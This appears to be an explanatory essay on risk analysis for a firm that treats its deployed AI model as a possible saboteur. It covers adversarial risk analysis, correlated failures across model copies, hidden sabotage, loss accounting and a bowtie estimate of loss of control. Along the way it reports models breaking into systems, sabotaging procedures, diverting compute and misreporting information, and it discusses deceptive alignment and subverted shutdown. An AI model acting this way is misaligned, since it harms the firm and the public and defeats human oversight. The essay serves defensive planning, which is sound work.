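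An attacker can also choose when to act. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes one who attacks only on a day when the chance of success is above some threshold. Suppose the firm's vulnerability changes daily and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. A model that attacks on the first day succeeds half the time. A model that waits for a day above 90% waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. A higher threshold lowers the frequency of attempts and raises vulnerability, so an analyst can't estimate either factor properly without some idea of the threshold, which isn't in the formula.

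### The dispute over terrorism risk

Brown and Cox wrote at the end of a long argument about terrorism. After the September 2001 attacks, the new US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked how to rank threats, and the national laboratories proposed the probabilistic methods that engineers had developed for reactor accidents. One result was a formula much like FAIR's, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, in which threat is the probability of an attack.

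In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) argued that methods based on this formula could fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most. One flaw is that the formula ignores correlations between its terms, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A's defences are down half the time. Its vulnerability is 40% when they are down and zero when they are up, so it averages 20%. System B's vulnerability is always 30%. If each system is attacked once a year and a successful attack does the same damage to either, the formula ranks B as the greater risk. But if the attacker strikes A only when its defences are down, A's vulnerability to those attacks is 40%, and A is the greater risk.

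Cox preferred a two-level calculation, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that response does the least damage.

Also in 2008, a committee of the National Research Council reviewed DHS's first assessment of bioterrorism, which covered 28 biological agents. Experts had supplied a probability for each choice a terrorist might make, and a computer had combined these probabilities in an event tree, a branching diagram of possible sequences. The committee objected that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It also rejected the assessment's treatment of repeated attacks, because the committee expected every assumption and value to change after the first attack. The same criticism applies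 to a FAIR analyst who uses the same frequency before and after a first act of sabotage. The committee unanimously advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, published in *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) imagined applying the same method before September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to planes as a weapon, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant.

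The small probabilities in that example mislead only an analyst who looks at each scenario alone, or who assumes the attacker chooses at random when it would pick the most damaging target. If there are 1,000 equally likely targets, each has a probability of one in a thousand, but adding up all 1,000 scenarios still gives the full risk.

In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that its intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' objectives when they gave their probabilities, and that one committee member had accepted that this was possible. DHS had polled other risk experts and found the matter open to debate. A simpler analysis that it ran in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. DHS also thought the committee's alternative models were unrealistic because they assumed that a terrorist always picks the most damaging attack. Even the US government, after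 a decade of modelling, could not always predict the damage from a biological attack. A better model would use the consequences that the terrorist expects, but nobody had data on those.

In 2010 Barry Ezell and colleagues, two of whom had advised the department on its reply, wrote that estimating the probability of a terrorist attack was not fundamentally different from estimating that of a natural disaster. Brown, who had sat on the committee, and Cox answered with small counterexamples. In one, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who reads the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. He chooses the third, so publishing the ranking makes it wrong.

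Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker chooses between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. A success against an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each. The attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and he switches to A in the 40% of cases where it wouldn't. Defending partly against both plans therefore saves 576,000 lives on average, while defending heavily against B alone saves 540,000, even though B is more likely to succeed.

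Past records can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox invented a history of attacks in which some attackers were elite and others ordinary:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

B works better for both groups, but the totals don't show this because elite attackers have nearly always chosen A. A defender who sees only the first row would therefore strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences drive attackers to B, about twice as many attacks will succeed in each group. The invented firm could make this mistake by pooling incidents from an old, weak version of its model with those from a new, strong one.

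Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. A later National Academies text on the department cited Cox's 2008 paper as a warning about the pitfalls of risk analysis tools.

The critics' argument is stronger when the attacker is a deployed model. DHS was probably right that terrorists can't predict which pathogen would do the most harm. But the firm's model reads the code and the incident reports, and may have seen that a backup has failed its last three tests when the analyst has not. The self-defeating ranking is also a practical danger if the firm stores its risk assessment on a system that the model can read. The firm can easily avoid this danger by keeping the document elsewhere and not asking the model to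 help write it.

### Adversarial risk analysis

David Banks, one of the committee members, worked with David Ríos Insua and Jesús Ríos on a method that makes the attack probability an output. They published it in 2009 under the name adversarial risk analysis. For a defender who moves first and an attacker who sees the defence, it works as follows:

1. The defender lists its possible defences, the attacker's possible attacks and the outcomes.
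2. For each pair of defence and attack, the defender estimates the probability of each outcome and how good or bad it would be for the defender.
3. The defender describes what the attacker values and believes. Since the defender is unsure of these, each one is a range instead of a single number.
4. A computer draws one value from every range and works out which attack would then be best for the attacker, given a particular defence. It repeats this many times.
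5. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is the probability of that attack against that defence.
6. The defender uses those probabilities to calculate the expected result of each defence, and picks the best.

In symbols, the fifth step is:

P(attack a | defence d) = P(a is the attacker's best choice, given d)

The attack probabilities therefore depend on the defence. A typical FAIR calculation raises resistance but assumes the attacker's behaviour stays the same. An adaptive attacker can respond to a stronger defence on one route by switching to another.

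Standard game theory also models both sides, but it usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least their probabilities. Adversarial risk analysis drops that assumption and solves the problem only for the defender. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) applies this method to companies. It models accidental threats as chance events and deliberate attacks as an attacker's decisions. That division would suit the invented firm's separate scenarios for error and sabotage.

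Two of the method's creators helped apply it to insiders in *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019). The paper describes an organisation choosing between anomaly-detection software, staff training and random audits. The insider sees the choice and then mounts a small, medium or large attack. Afterwards the organisation may or may not identify the culprit, and decides how far to upgrade its defences.

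The researchers first had the organisation guess the attack probabilities. It guessed that an insider facing the detection software would keep the attack small 80% of the time. On that guess, training was the best defence, with an expected score of −7.6 against −9.9 for the software. (The scores combine cost and outcome on an arbitrary scale.) The researchers then simulated the insider's decision 1,000 times for each defence. Against the software, a large attack was the insider's best option in 84% of the simulations. Large attacks were also the ones the software was most likely to stop and trace, so modelling the attacker raised the software's score to 8.8. The score for training fell to −10.65, and the recommendation changed from training to the software.

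The numbers are illustrative, and the result does not depend only on the attacker. When Joshi and colleagues added the organisation's culture, reasoning that staff who feel watched are less likely to report a colleague, training came out best with either set of attack probabilities. They also note that nobody had yet worked out how to test how sensitive the method's answers are to errors in the attacker's assumed aims.

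### Goals that nobody can fill in

Step 3 is the hard one when the attacker is a misaligned model. Joshi and colleagues assumed that their insider wanted to succeed, stay hidden and keep the organisation from upgrading its defences, so that future attacks would work too. Those are reasonable guesses about a person who steals data. The ranges cover uncertainty about how much the insider cares about each aim.

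They do not cover uncertainty about what kind of thing the attacker cares about. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) states that the defender must assume the form of the attacker's utility function, the formula that scores each outcome for the attacker. For an AI model, that form is uncertain. The incidents so far suggest several aims. Mythos 5 broke into real systems to finish an exercise, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged a procedure it objected to. A model might also have no stable aim and respond differently to small changes in its instructions. Joshi and colleagues mention that the method can accommodate attackers who don't think strategically, but the defender still has to specify how such an attacker would decide.

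Suppose a hostile model will make one attempt, either to leak a firm's customer data or to delete it, and each would cost the firm $5 million. The firm can afford only one of three options. A filter on outgoing traffic would cut the expected cost of a leak to $0.5 million, and offline backups would do the same for deletion. Cheaper versions of both, bought together, would cut the expected cost of either attack to $2 million.

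| What the model wants | Filter only | Backups only | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get data out | $0.5 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| To destroy records | $5 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| To harm the firm by any route | $5 million | $5 million | $2 million |

A model that wants to harm the firm by any route takes whichever one the firm has left open, so neither of the single defences reduces the loss. The filter alone is the best purchase only if the firm is more than two-thirds sure that the model wants to get data out. Nobody could claim to be that sure of a goal that the developers didn't intend. The mixed defence limits the loss to $2 million whatever the model wants. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of choice, which they call robust optimisation. The defender lists the attack probabilities that it can't rule out and picks the defence whose worst result across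 all of them is least bad.

The firm can at least replace some of its guesses about the attacker with observation. It can instruct a copy of its model to do as much damage as possible in a replica of production, then change the defences and watch what the copy attacks next. An employer can't test a disloyal engineer this way. The test would show what the model treats as the firm's weak points and how it adapts. But the testers choose the goal, so the firm would have to repeat the test with several goals and would still not know which one a misaligned model would pursue.

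### Repairing the model, and the price in estimates

The most natural way to account for shared causes in a Bayesian network is to add a hidden variable for whether the model is misaligned, which the firm can't observe directly. The simulation draws the variable's value once for all copies, and every factor it influences depends on that value.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is misaligned. If it is, it makes one attempt this year, with a 50% chance of success, on a target worth $20 million. If it isn't, it makes no attempts, and the firm's only data are on ordinary mistakes, one in ten of which gets through, at a cost of $1 million each. Averaging each factor over the two cases gives 0.05 attempts, a vulnerability of 0.12 and a loss of $1.95 million, which multiply to an expected loss of $11,700 for the year. The correct figure is 5% × 1 × 50% × $20 million, or $500,000, about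 43 times as high. The first figure is too low because all three factors are higher when the model is misaligned, and averaging them separately ignores that.

The network also lets evidence about one factor change the estimates of the others. If the firm discovers that the model has weakened a test, the probability of misalignment, the expected attempts and the expected loss all go up. SaferAI's network has a similar structure with benchmark scores at the top, though it leaves out other links between factors.

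Adding a cause to the model requires one probability that nobody can measure well, plus a second value for every factor that depends on it. The number of values grows quickly as more causes are added. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an essay on predicting catastrophe from misaligned AI, gives a simple example. If there is a 30% chance that a very capable AI is feasible by some date, and an 80% chance that somebody builds it if it is feasible, the chance that it exists is 24%. Adding a second condition, whether anybody has enough incentive, changes the answer to about 17% and doubles the number of conditional probabilities from two to four. A factor with five yes-or-no causes would need 32 conditional probabilities.

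Nuclear engineers use a simpler correction for parts that fail together. They estimate the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables every component of that type. For similar pumps or valves, it is often between 1% and 10%. The earlier case, in which one-tenth of each copy's risk was shared, has a beta factor of 10%. The method needs only one extra estimate for each group of copies. Engineers can base that estimate on decades of pump failures at many plants, but the firm has no record of copies turning hostile together. The method also assumes that a shared failure disables every component in the group. More detailed versions allow for two, three or four components failing at once, but they need roughly one estimate for each possible number, which is unworkable for 1,000 copies.

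A copula, a more general tool common in finance, is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one. It lets the analyst keep the existing range for each factor and specify how the factors move together. The usual kind, the Gaussian copula, requires a correlation for each pair of quantities. FAIR's four factors (attempts, capability, resistance and loss) form six pairs. A thousand copies form 499,500 pairs, but the analyst can assume that every pair has the same correlation and estimate only that one number.

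The choice of copula is an assumption too, and it matters most in the extreme cases. For the 1,000 copies, these four ways of linking them all give an expected loss of $1 million a year:

| Link between copies | Chance of a year without loss | Chance that more than half of them cause a loss in one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Practically zero |
| Beta factor of 10% | 41% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 | 86% | About 1 in 160,000 |
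| One shared state | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

In ordinary years, copies look almost independent under a beta factor of 10% and closely linked under the Gaussian copula, yet the beta factor makes a disaster about 16 times as likely. The firm therefore can't choose between these repairs by checking which one fits a few years of losses. It would have to consider what links the copies. A shared goal or a faulty upgrade resembles a beta factor more than a Gaussian copula, because it can affect every copy at once.

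None of those repairs deals with an attacker that chooses its attacks. The firm would need adversarial risk analysis or some other model of a game, which requires far more estimates. In the insider example, with only three defences and three sizes of attack, deriving the attack probabilities took 99 distributions for the insider's values and beliefs, whereas guessing them took nine numbers. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) carries out the analysis inside a Bayesian network, so the firm could combine it with a hidden variable, but somebody would still have to supply the estimates.

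Games can also include feedback that a chain of factors can't represent. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms give computing power to AI agents that may divert some of it to an unauthorised task. Diversion makes useful computing more valuable in production, which discourages further diversion. It also raises the risk of a loss that everybody bears, and that risk reduces the return to honest work more than it reduces the agent's reward for diverting. The economy can settle at a low or a high level of diversion. In such a setting, attempts and expected loss depend on each other, so an analyst can't estimate one first and then multiply.

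*Friend or Foe* (2025) models a designer who relies on an AI of unknown alignment. It shows that an adversarial AI can always report that useful information is useless, and the designer then fails to act on it. A list of attacks could easily omit this option.

Anthropic avoids multiplication when it scores people who misuse its models for cyberattacks. It adds up three elements: the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the impact. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that multiplying would reduce the score to zero whenever one element was missing. For example, an inexperienced user who accidentally produced a self-spreading exploit would score zero because intent was missing. Adding gives such cases a score above zero, but the paper says that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The firm could therefore use a score like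 this to decide which incidents to investigate first, but not as a figure in a budget.

| Repair | What it corrects | Extra estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden alignment variable | Copies and factors that share a cause | The chance of misalignment, and a second value for each factor it affects |
| Beta factor | Copies that fail together | One share for each group of copies |
| Copula | Quantities that rise and fall together | A correlation for each pair, and the type of copula |
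| Adversarial risk analysis | An attacker that adapts to the defences | Ranges for all the attacker's values and beliefs |
| Worst-case game | An attacker that adapts to the defences | The vulnerability and cost of each route |

The worst-case game is the easiest way to account for the attacker's choices, because it assumes that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible and so needs no other estimate of its goals. DHS's objection that this exaggerates the attacker's knowledge still applies, but it is weaker when the attacker is an AI model that maintains the systems it might attack.

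The firm could combine that game with the hidden variable. In each simulated year, it would draw once to decide whether the model is hostile. If so, the firm would use the most damaging route available to the model instead of the average one. With a 5% chance of hostility, the ten systems from the earlier example and a $5 million loss, the expected loss is 5% × 50% × $5 million, or $125,000 a year. If the model picked a target at random, the figure would be $14,750. The larger figure requires only one estimate that the firm didn't already have, but it covers only the routes on the firm's list. A model that finds an eleventh system that the firm overlooked could cause a larger expected loss than this worst case.

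## Losses that are hidden, borne by others or too large to price

Most of the calculations so far put the cost of a successful act of sabotage at $5 million. That figure depends more on how the firm counts its losses than on the defences.

### How FAIR counts a loss

In Open FAIR, a loss is money lost by the primary stakeholder, the person or organisation that owns the damaged asset or is accountable for it. The Open Group sorts such losses into six forms. Suppose the invented firm's $5 million is an average based on these invented figures:

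| Form of loss | What it covers | Direct cost | Further cost if outsiders react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Income lost during an outage, and pay for staff who can't work | $1.5 million | None |
| Response | Staff time, lawyers and public relations | $0.7 million | $0.5 million |
| Replacement | Rebuilding or replacing what was damaged | $0.3 million | None |
| Fines and judgments | Penalties and settlements | None | $2 million |
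| Competitive advantage | Future business lost to rivals, for instance after a trade secret leaks | None | None |
| Reputation | Future business lost because outsiders think less of the firm | None | $2.5 million |
| Total | | $2.5 million | $5 million |

The direct costs of an incident are the primary loss, and the costs that arise when outsiders react to it are the secondary loss. The Open Group treats these outsiders as new threat agents, because a customer who sues is also acting against the firm's assets. If each incident causes a primary loss of $2.5 million and half of them also cause a secondary loss of $5 million, the average cost is $2.5 million + (0.5 × $5 million) = $5 million, although each incident costs either $2.5 million or $7.5 million. Secondary losses can also set off further reactions until the organisation fails, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did in 2002.

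Loss magnitude also depends on how much damage an attacker can do after getting past the defences. The Open Group calls this threat competence and distinguishes it from threat capability. A model that maintains the billing system could score poorly on hacking tests and still be very good at choosing which records to corrupt.

### Sabotage that nobody finds

Open FAIR counts a loss only after it has been observed. Until then, The Open Group says, the event "can be considered a Threat Event", the same category as a failed attempt. This rule makes some sense for an intruder who has gained access to a system but not yet used it. It works badly for a model that quietly corrupts invoices, because the firm loses money on every wrong invoice whether or not anybody notices.

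The firm can correct its count if it knows what share of such acts it finds. If it finds one in five and knows of two, the best estimate is 2 / 0.2 = 10 acts, eight of them undiscovered. This estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 29 acts. If the firm has found nothing, the same calculation gives zero, but a firm with 13 acts in a year would still have a 5% chance of finding none.

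The one-in-five rate could come from the changes the firm plants to test its reviewers. Real sabotage might be better hidden, which would make the true total higher.

An uncorrected count also makes a firm look worse when it improves its monitoring. If the true number of cases stays at ten but better monitoring raises the share found from one in five to four in five, known cases rise from two to eight. A manager who saw only the known cases would think sabotage had quadrupled.

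The cost of a model's harmful act can rise sharply while the act stays hidden. If the firm keeps backups for 90 days, it can restore data that the model corrupted last month. Once 90 days have passed since the corruption, every backup contains the corrupted data, and the firm may have to rebuild its records from paper or from its customers' copies. The average cost of cases found early is therefore a poor estimate of what the rest cost.

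Secrecy may also save the firm money. Outsiders can't react to an incident they haven't connected to the firm, so sabotage that stays secret causes no secondary loss. In a FAIR analysis, a lower chance that customers find out lowers the estimated risk, even if customers are worse off for not knowing.

### Harm to people outside the firm

The Open Group tells analysts to estimate secondary losses as costs to the primary stakeholder, not as the harm that outsiders suffer. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the model has a 1% chance each year of altering customers' records, at a cost to them of $40 million, and that the customers trace the damage to the firm a quarter of the time and then recover $8 million from it. The customers' expected harm is $400,000 a year before compensation, but the firm's expected payment is $20,000 a year.

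A safeguard that costs $100,000 a year and halves the chance of this event would prevent $200,000 of expected harm but save the firm only $10,000 in payments. A finance director relying on the FAIR figure would reject it. The calculation is correct as a measure of how much the firm itself stands to lose.

A firm also can't pay out more than it has. The Open Group distinguishes an organisation's capacity for loss, which is how much it can lose and stay solvent, from its tolerance, which is how much its managers are willing to risk. If the invented firm has $20 million in reserve, harm of $1 billion and harm of $100 billion would both bankrupt it and cost its owners the same. The billion-dollar loss from identical copies acting together would therefore fall mostly on other people.

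A regulator could use the same method with the public as the primary stakeholder, but it would have to put a price on deaths or count them separately. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, counts them separately. According to Jackson and colleagues, it defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, whoever suffers it.

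### When there is no average loss

Even a regulator that counted everyone's losses might not be able to calculate a meaningful average. The St. Petersburg paradox shows why. A game pays $2 with a probability of one half, $4 with a probability of one quarter, $8 with a probability of one eighth, and so on without end. Each possible payment adds $1 to the average, so the average is infinite. Yet few people would pay more than $20 to play, as Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*.

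Large losses can follow a similar pattern. In a Pareto distribution, a common model for them, the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

P(loss > x) = (θ / x)<sup>α</sup>

Here θ is the smallest loss and α, the tail parameter, sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. The average loss is infinite if α is 1 or less. Chen and Wang list studies that put α between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses and for losses from nuclear accidents.

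If α is 0.65, losses ten times as large are about 4.5 times as rare. Losses between $10 million and $100 million therefore add about 2.2 times as much to the average as those between $1 million and $10 million. Losses between $100 million and $1 billion add about 2.2 times as much again, and the pattern continues for each larger range, so the sum grows without limit. If α were above 1, each range would add less than the one before, and the sum would approach a finite limit.

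One objection is that the world contains a finite amount of money. Chen and Wang agree, but warn that limiting the losses may give varying or even misleading results. The table below uses invented inputs to show how much the limit matters. The smallest loss is $1 million, α is 0.65, and the firm suffers 0.008 losses a year, the figure for its human engineers. Any loss above the limit is counted as equal to the limit.

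| Upper limit on a loss | Average cost of a loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $30 million | $240,000 |
| $1 trillion | $360 million | $2.9 million |
| $100 trillion | $1.8 billion | $14 million |

In every row, half of all losses are below $2.9 million. The firm could never tell from its own records which row is right, but its estimated yearly loss varies about sixtyfold depending on the limit.

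Simulation doesn't help, because two runs could give very different yearly averages. A run of 100,000 years would contain about 800 losses, and if they had no upper limit, more than a third of their total cost would on average come from the largest one. The log-normal distribution, which The Open Group suggests for fat tails, avoids this problem only because its average is always finite. An analyst who chooses it has already assumed that the worst losses are rare enough not to dominate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates the total risk when tails are fat, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

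*Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) proves that spreading exposure across independent Pareto losses with infinite means raises the chance of a large total loss. With α at 0.65, an insurer that covers a tenth of each of ten such risks is about 2.2 times as likely to lose more than a given very large amount as one that covers the whole of a single risk.

The firm can still calculate the chance that a loss exceeds a given amount. With the inputs in the table, the chance of losing more than its $20 million reserve is about one in 880 each year, whichever upper limit applies. That figure is more useful than the average loss for judging whether the firm could survive. It still depends on α, and published estimates of α come from past cyber losses, which may be a poor guide to sabotage by a model.

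### Attempts to put a number on loss of control

The largest losses in this field would come from loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues rank 12 such scenarios from earlier research by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy for both. Their mildest category, deviation, covers events below the US government's economic threshold for national-level events. The next, bounded loss of control, covers great damage that people could still contain, perhaps at great expense. Strict loss of control means human extinction. A dollar figure can help separate the first two categories, but it makes little sense for extinction because nobody would be left to bear the loss.

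A study from June 2026 estimates the probability of loss of control with bowtie analysis. A bowtie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left might prevent the event, and those on the right might limit the damage. The study calculates the left side with a fault tree, which works back from the event to its causes, and the right side with an event tree, which works forward to the outcomes. Both methods became established through a 1975 study of US reactor accidents.

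The central event is loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. The study gives each of six threats a starting probability, then multiplies it by the probability that every barrier against that threat fails. For deceptive alignment, the starting probability is 20%. The barriers are training the AI to accept correction (60% probability of failure), monitoring it (50%), and alignment techniques that still work on more capable systems (45%). The result is 20% × 60% × 50% × 45% = 2.7%.

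| Threat | Starting probability | Chance that all its barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Irreversible lock-in of values | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Subverted shutdown | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse of aligned AI | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |

The contributions add up to 12.4% before rounding. The study also gave every input a range and ran 1,000 simulations, which produced a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The total is about 0.3% a year if spread evenly over the years to 2070.

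The interval is much too narrow for inputs this uncertain because the simulation draws each input independently, so high values for some tend to cancel low values for others. The total would be about 4% if every input were at the bottom of its range and about 30% if every input were at the top. Errors in the same direction are quite plausible, since one expert's estimates may be correlated. In the study's sensitivity test, changing only the starting probabilities moved the result from 8.2% to 17.9%, well outside the interval.

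The inputs have weak support. The study takes them from expert surveys, books and reports, but its notes repeatedly say that the value is inferred and that no source gives it directly. The failure rate for containing an AI in an isolated system rests partly on role-playing exercises in which one person tried to talk another into letting an imaginary AI out. The study also presents its agreement with expert estimates as support for the result, although it used some of the same experts' estimates as inputs.

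The study's conclusion about severity appears to be mistaken. It rates the six consequences from 7 to 10 and reports an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 if control is lost, which it takes as a sign that the barriers on the right would work. But its formula has already multiplied each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the 1.85 doesn't show that losing control would be mild. Without that factor the total is about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds together six consequences that could all happen.

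Bowtie and event-tree analysis also assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* points out. The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after Nancy Leveson's book on system safety, describes loss of control as an unfolding process. An AI might weaken one form of oversight, making the next easier to weaken. But in a bowtie, each barrier keeps the same strength no matter how many others have failed.

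The study is most useful as a list of assumptions that critics can change. For example, anyone who wants the risk from misalignment alone can remove malicious misuse, which lowers the total to about 10%. The 12.8% estimate is too weak a basis for a budget or a safety limit. It also covers all advanced AI, so the invented firm can't use it as the chance that its own model is hostile.

### What a risk threshold would have to specify

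Aviation and nuclear power have numerical limits on the risk of disaster. Murray and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or 114,155 years of continuous flight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation and one large early release of radioactive material per 100,000 years.

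Each of these limits specifies an event, a unit of exposure and a rate. The nuclear benchmarks also separate damage inside the plant from harm outside it, because a containment building may hold even if the core melts. AI developers' thresholds are usually much vaguer. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which sets no measurable limit. California's law does specify the size of the harm, at 50 deaths or $1 billion, but it doesn't limit how often such an event may happen.

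The unit used to set a limit on disasters matters a great deal for a deployed model. If the invented firm's 2,000 copies run all year, they accumulate 17.5 million hours, so a limit of one disaster per billion copy-hours would allow one every 57 years. At the firm's 3 million tasks a year, a limit of one per billion tasks would allow one every 333 years. A developer running a million copies all year could cause almost nine disasters a year and stay within the hourly limit. A limit per aircraft hour also allows more disasters as air traffic grows, but a failure on one aircraft seldom brings down the others. Copies of a model could all fail at once, so a threshold would need to cover the whole deployment over a year as well as each copy.

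It would also have to specify whose losses count and whether the limit applies to total or conditional risk. Murray and colleagues suggest setting a limit for a broad category of harm, assigning a share of it to one scenario, and then calculating how strong the defences must be. Suppose a regulator allows a one in 1,000 chance a year of billion-dollar sabotage by one developer's model, and assigns a tenth of that to sabotage through software updates. The limit for that scenario is then one in 10,000 a year. If the regulator assumes a 5% chance that the model is hostile, the defences may have at most a 0.2% chance a year of failing against a hostile model.

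To show by experience alone that disasters happen less than once per billion tasks, the firm would need 3 billion tasks without one, or 1,000 years of work. Aircraft makers instead test components and calculate how often a dangerous combination of them would fail together, but this is much harder to do for an attacker that adapts. Anyone setting a threshold would therefore need to specify which tests are acceptable, how much confidence they must give, and how to allow for sabotage that nobody has found.

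Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that many current risk models may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Adding up the scenarios on a firm's list could show that the firm exceeds a limit, but a total below the limit wouldn't show that the firm is safe. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. They also describe a proposal by Touzet and colleagues to combine probabilities with guarantees against unacceptable outcomes. The invented firm could apply this to its backups by keeping one copy offline, where the AI model can't reach it, though it would still have to check that the copy was clean when it was made.
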